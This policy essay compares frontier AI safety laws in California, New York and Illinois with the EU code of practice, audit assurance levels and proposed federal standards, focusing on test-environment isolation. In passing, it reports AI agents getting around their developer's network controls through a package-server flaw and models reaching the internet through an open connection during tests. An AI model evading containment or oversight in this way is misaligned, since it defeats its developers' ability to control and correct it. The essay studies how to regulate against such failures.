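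Publishing the specification's evidence, such as the inventory, the firewall settings and any unrepaired flaws, could help an attacker, or a future model that reads it in training. The ten clauses themselves would be of little help, so a company could publish them with the date and result of each test, and show the rest to an auditor. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* notes that access to technical information makes an audit more reliable but increases the security risk. Using the company's own auditors limits that exposure but makes their independence more doubtful. For a handful of frontier developers, having outside auditors run the scripts on the company's premises looks like a reasonable compromise, provided that the auditors can also publish a failure.

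## Laws and auditors that rely on a company's own framework

OpenAI and Anthropic can rewrite their sandbox rules whenever they like, and until recently neither risked a fine for breaking a promise in its framework. Laws in California, New York and Illinois now require the largest AI developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it or risk a fine, but each company still decides how much to promise.

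### The wording in three states

The three laws share most of their text. Their main duties apply to a "large frontier developer", a company that uses more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train a model and, with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. Its framework must cover ten topics, including danger thresholds, incident response and the use of outside assessors. The table compares California's SB 53, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces, with the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, better known as SB 315.

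| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework duty begins | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2028 |
| The framework must describe | How the company "approaches" each topic | "In detail" how the company "handles" each topic | How the company "approaches" each topic |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the company has good reason to believe it happened | As in New York |
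| Largest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one | As in New York, in the version the state Senate passed |
| Outside audit | Not required | Not required | Every year from 2028 |

MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* reports that most of the Illinois law takes effect at the start of 2027. Companies will have to register with the state from then, but the framework requirement starts a year later.

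All three laws use the same wording on security, requiring the framework to describe the company's practices to "secure unreleased model weights from unauthorized modification or transfer" by people inside or outside the company. This wording identifies what to protect and covers insiders, but it doesn't specify how strong an attacker the practices should withstand, so a company could cover the topic by describing only locked doors and passwords.

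"Unreleased" is also undefined. A company that sells access to a model over the internet has released the model, but its customers never receive the weights. The sensible reading is that those weights are still unreleased and the company must describe how it protects them, but a company that wanted to say less could argue otherwise.

The security topic covers theft and tampering, and none of the ten topics mentions test environments. The closest is the tenth, which covers managing catastrophic risk from a company's internal use of its models, including risk from models that get around oversight. The laws don't specify whether running a model in a test counts as internal use. Giving a model to an outside firm mainly for evaluation is not "deployment" under the laws, so the duties that begin with deployment would not have applied when Anthropic gave its models to Irregular for testing.

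### Why vague text is safer

A large developer can break these laws by failing to follow its own framework or by making a "materially false or misleading" statement about catastrophic risk, how it manages that risk, or whether it follows its framework. The laws exempt statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, but this exception doesn't cover breaches of the framework.

Suppose one company's framework promises that "no test machine can reach the internet", while another's promises to "isolate test environments as appropriate". Both companies then discover an open connection that nobody knew about. The first may be excused for making a false statement it honestly believed, but it has still broken its framework and could face a penalty. The second had the same fault in its network but probably hasn't broken its framework, because it never made a checkable promise.

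The energy company Xcel warned regulators about the same incentive in the power industry. There, a company with a vague plan still had to meet standards it had not written. The three state laws set no minimum level of security, so a company with a vague framework has no such standards to meet under those laws.

The laws do constrain companies a little. A company that materially changes its framework must publish the new version, with a justification, within 30 days. California and Illinois bar companies from retaliating against staff who work on serious risks and report violations. New York's law also calls for detail, so its attorney general could argue that a framework made up of phrases like "as appropriate" falls short. But a company can still weaken a promise before publishing its justification, and it doesn't have to publish one if it never made the promise.

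The penalties are small for companies of this size. For a company at the threshold of $500 million in annual revenue, a $1 million penalty equals about 18 hours of revenue. The texts don't specify whether a month-long breach counts as one violation or thirty. Only the state attorneys general can sue under these laws, so Hugging Face could not have used them against OpenAI.

It is too early to tell whether the laws have made frameworks vaguer. Anthropic's less specific version 3 took effect less than two months after California's law did, but the company gave other reasons for the rewrite. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* for the new laws and kept its *Preparedness Framework* as a separate document, so it is unclear which of its promises are now legally binding. SB 53 defines a framework as documented "technical and organizational protocols" for handling catastrophic risks,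 and both documents seem to fit. If a court counted only the *Frontier Governance Framework*, the security practices that the *Preparedness Framework* requires for High models would remain voluntary commitments.

New York's bill originally set a minimum standard. The version that the legislature passed in June 2025 required companies to have "reasonable" safety protocols and cybersecurity protections, and prohibited them from releasing models that posed unreasonable catastrophic risks, according to *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI). *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a law firm's summary, reports that the governor signed the bill that December after negotiating changes, and that the amendment containing those changes became law in March 2026. The amendment replaced the original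 text with a requirement that companies publish their own framework and comply with it.

ARI objects, correctly, that the public has no recourse against a company that follows a weak framework, although the LabMD ruling shows how hard "reasonable" can be to enforce. New York replaced a vague duty that applied to everyone with one that is only as precise as each company makes it.

### Would the 2026 incidents have counted?

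The reporting duty covers only a narrowly defined "critical safety incident". Theft of weights or loss of control counts if it leads to death or injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts, but the risk must be of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or doing more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. Nobody was hurt in the attack on Hugging Face, and nothing published about it suggests damage on that scale.

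The remaining category might fit. It covers a model that uses "deceptive techniques" against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. OpenAI's agents did get around the company's network controls, but lawyers could easily disagree about whether exploiting a flaw in a package server is deceptive and whether the attack showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

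The definition also excludes behaviour during an evaluation "designed to elicit" it. OpenAI designed its test to elicit hacking of set targets and did not ask the agents to subvert its own controls, so the exclusion probably wouldn't help the company. Anthropic's incidents look even less reportable, because its models used a connection that was already open.

If OpenAI did file a report, the public can't see it, because California exempts these reports from its public records law. From January 2027, the state must publish a yearly summary, but only with anonymised and combined information. This confidentiality may protect details an attacker could use, but it also prevents outsiders from learning how the state interprets the definition, or whether it accepted a company's account of why an incident didn't qualify.

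The law's effect therefore depends heavily on the officials who apply it. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, argues that how California implements SB 53 will affect AI governance elsewhere in the United States and abroad.

### How the EU code dropped a fixed level

The European Union came closer to setting a minimum. Companies can sign its voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The third draft, from March 2025, gave signatories a security goal of at least RAND's SL3 or an equivalent. An assessor would still have had to judge whether a company had met that goal, but every signatory would have aimed to stop the same class of attacker.

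The final code, published in July 2025, has each signatory define its own security goal by stating which attackers its protections are meant to stop. These must include insiders and outside attackers who don't work for a state. An appendix lists measures for meeting the goal, and a signatory may replace many of them with others that achieve the same objective. One listed measure against insiders is to sandbox models to make it harder for them to copy themselves out.

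The final text is weaker than SL3 because it doesn't specify how capable those attackers are. It is stronger than the American laws because a company has to say whom it is defending against, and an assessor can compare the company's measures with a common list. It initially lets the company decide on substitutions.

A company can follow the code's structure without promising much security. METR (2025) published a sample framework based mainly on the code's safety and security chapter, with example language and blanks for a company to fill in. METR warned that the sample might not fully comply and said it did not believe the sample "reduces risks to acceptable levels".

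The AI Act is binding even on companies that refuse to sign the code. Since August 2026, the European Commission's AI Office has been able to demand documents, evaluate models and require a company to reduce a risk. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Unlike the American attorneys general, it can therefore challenge a company for setting its stated goal too low, as well as for missing it.

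### What an auditor could conclude

An outside audit can show whether a company followed its written commitments, but audits vary in how much the auditor accepts without checking. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show how much confidence an audit deserves.

| Level | What the auditor sees and trusts | What the auditor can conclude | Feasible now? |
|---|---|---|---|
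| AAL-1 | Relies heavily on information from the company | Mainly how a particular system behaves | Yes, the best of current practice |
| AAL-2 | Sees more private information and relies less on the company's statements | How well the company manages risk more broadly | A near-term goal for the leading developers |
| AAL-3 | Takes fewer assumptions for granted | More about all relevant systems, processes and risks | No |
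| AAL-4 | Takes the fewest assumptions for granted | That the company is not deceiving the auditor about anything significant | No |

Suppose a company claims that none of its test environments can reach the internet. At AAL-1, an auditor might examine one environment that the company has chosen, read the logs it supplies, and conclude that this environment appeared to be offline. At AAL-2, the auditor might choose the environments, interview the engineers and compare their answers with purchasing and network records. The conclusion would then cover the company's testing in general, but it would still assume that nobody had hidden a cluster. Only AAL-4 would remove that assumption. (The details of this example are invented.)

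These assurance levels describe how well somebody has checked a company's security, while RAND's security levels describe which attackers the company can probably stop. An auditor could confirm with great confidence that a company has reached only SL1. A company that advertises "SL3" should also state the assurance level of the audit behind it.

Brundage and colleagues propose that each audit finding list the assumptions it depends on and expire automatically when one of them stops being true. They also want a body that oversees auditors and can withdraw their accreditation. Finally, they want standard terms of engagement so that companies can't shop around for a lenient firm.

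### The Illinois audits

From January 2028, Illinois will require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. MultiState reports that advocates pushed for a similar requirement in California and New York, but neither final law included it. The Illinois rules on independence are fairly strict. The developer and auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and the developer can't make payment depend on the result, though it still chooses and pays its auditor.

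The auditor gets all materials "reasonably necessary" for the job, including unredacted versions of what the company has published. The company can insist that the auditor read them on its premises and take no notes. This access should be enough to inspect firewall settings and traffic logs. The Act doesn't specify whether access to "materials" includes running a scan from inside a test cluster, which would be a better check than reading a log the company has prepared.

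The auditor's report must:

- describe whether the company has "substantially complied" with the law's framework section;
- explain any material deviations and recommend improvements;
- assess the company's internal controls in detail;
- set out the methods used, the information reviewed and any conflicts of interest.

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy. The state's emergency management agency and attorney general also receive the redacted copy. Even if they ask for access, the Act lets the company keep its redactions.

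The main limit is that the section requires a company to comply with its own framework, so the audit covers whether the company kept its own promises. If the framework says that staff isolate test environments "as appropriate", the auditor can check that someone made a decision about isolation, but has no standard for calling the decision wrong. The assessment of internal controls gives a determined auditor some room to criticise, but even an audit with AAL-2 access could confirm very little.

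Illinois expects auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but few such standards exist for frontier AI. In June 2026 the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) criticised OpenAI's proposals for a federal law because they relied on evaluation methods and a supply of certified assessors that "do not yet exist". It expected these to take years to build, and Illinois left about a year and a half. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the White House's AI task force has given companies much less time, telling frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by 31 December 2026.

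### Proposals for a federal minimum

The federal government already influences which models reach the public, but not through published standards. ARI writes that in June 2026 the Trump administration effectively restricted Anthropic's Mythos-class models and asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6 for a time. In August, ARI (2026) said the administration was regularly preventing releases based on "unspecified criteria". CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the White House finalised a voluntary testing framework in August but had not released it by September. Companies can't show that they meet unpublished criteria, and the public can't tell whether officials apply them evenly.

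After the summer's incidents, a coalition that included Consumer Reports and the Future of Life Institute sent the Senate a letter, dated 16 September and published by ARI (2026). It called for mandatory government-set safety standards, mandatory independent audits, and freedom for states to go further. ARI's own plan would keep company frameworks but hold each to minimum federal standards. Companies would then have much less to gain from vague commitments, because they would have to meet the minimum even if they had promised less.

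*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, a proposal with no named author that appeared in Washington in November, goes further. NIST, the Department of Energy's laboratories and the defence, intelligence and health agencies would jointly define hazard levels for AI models and the safeguards each level requires. The levels would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, and would be based on the government's categories for nuclear facilities and its biosafety levels for laboratories. The agencies would test the levels against real incidents and publish them within six months.

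Federal examiners would also work inside the leading companies, much as Pentagon staff monitor production at weapons factories. They would have full access to facilities and models, and could test a model's safeguards while the company was still building it. The examiners would have a standard that the company had not written, which would fix the weakness in the Illinois audits.

The biosafety comparison is imperfect because a laboratory can look up a known virus's level before receiving it, while an AI company has to test a new model before anyone can assign it a level. The company therefore needs a containment rule for models that don't have a level yet. It could, for example, treat every new model as one level more dangerous than its predecessor until the tests are complete.

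Congress now has three serious bills on frontier AI, according to Hashim and colleagues: Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, and a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act by three House members. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to run evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. MONITOR would require approval before any advanced model is released, while FRONTIER is the least prescriptive. None would override stronger state laws.

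### The case against fixed levels

The large developers don't object to regulation as such. Anthropic (2026) proposes that companies test for a defined set of catastrophic risks, show how they have reduced them, and answer to an agency with authority to act. But it says it is more confident about some parts of its plan than others, and it calls the discipline of evaluating frontier AI "young". If that is right, hazard levels written in six months could rest on tests that experts abandon a year later.

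OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* asks for institutions that can experiment and "update standards over time", and warns against locking today's industry structure into law. A company with thousands of staff can afford a fixed set of expensive safeguards much more easily than a new competitor, so strict levels might protect the companies they were meant to restrain. In October, after its own incident, OpenAI still preferred to start with safeguards that have consensus and strengthen them as models improve.

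Others worry more about having several sets of rules. Senator Maria Cantwell outlined six principles for federal action in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026). Londono responded for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* (2026). Londono accepted that a federal framework could help consumers and industry, but only if it replaced state laws, and called a regulatory patchwork "costly, confusing, and self-defeating". The three state laws are so similar that the cost is probably modest so far, but it would grow if each state wrote its own technical minimum.

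Power companies' experience supports the concern about speed, since fixing the single word "direct" took four years. An AI standard that changed that slowly would be out of date for most of the time it was in force. Fixed levels could also discourage honest testing, because a company that found a dangerous ability would have to pay for stronger safeguards, which it might avoid by testing less thoroughly.

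These objections apply mostly to measuring how dangerous a model is. They are much weaker against a requirement to check, before each test, that the test machines can't reach the internet. Engineers already know how to run this check, it costs a new competitor little, and it doesn't depend on the model's hazard level. A legislature could require it now and wait to set hazard levels until the science improves.

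New York may be able to require more specific frameworks without a new law, because the RAISE Act lets the state's new AI office adopt rules to implement the Act and consider additional publication requirements. The office could define "in detail" so that every framework must name the attackers it covers, the boundary of each test environment, the permitted exceptions and the test for compliance. The office probably couldn't decide how strong the security must be. But under such a rule, a company that answered "as appropriate" would have failed to publish a compliant framework, and the attorney general could seek a penalty for the vagueness alone.
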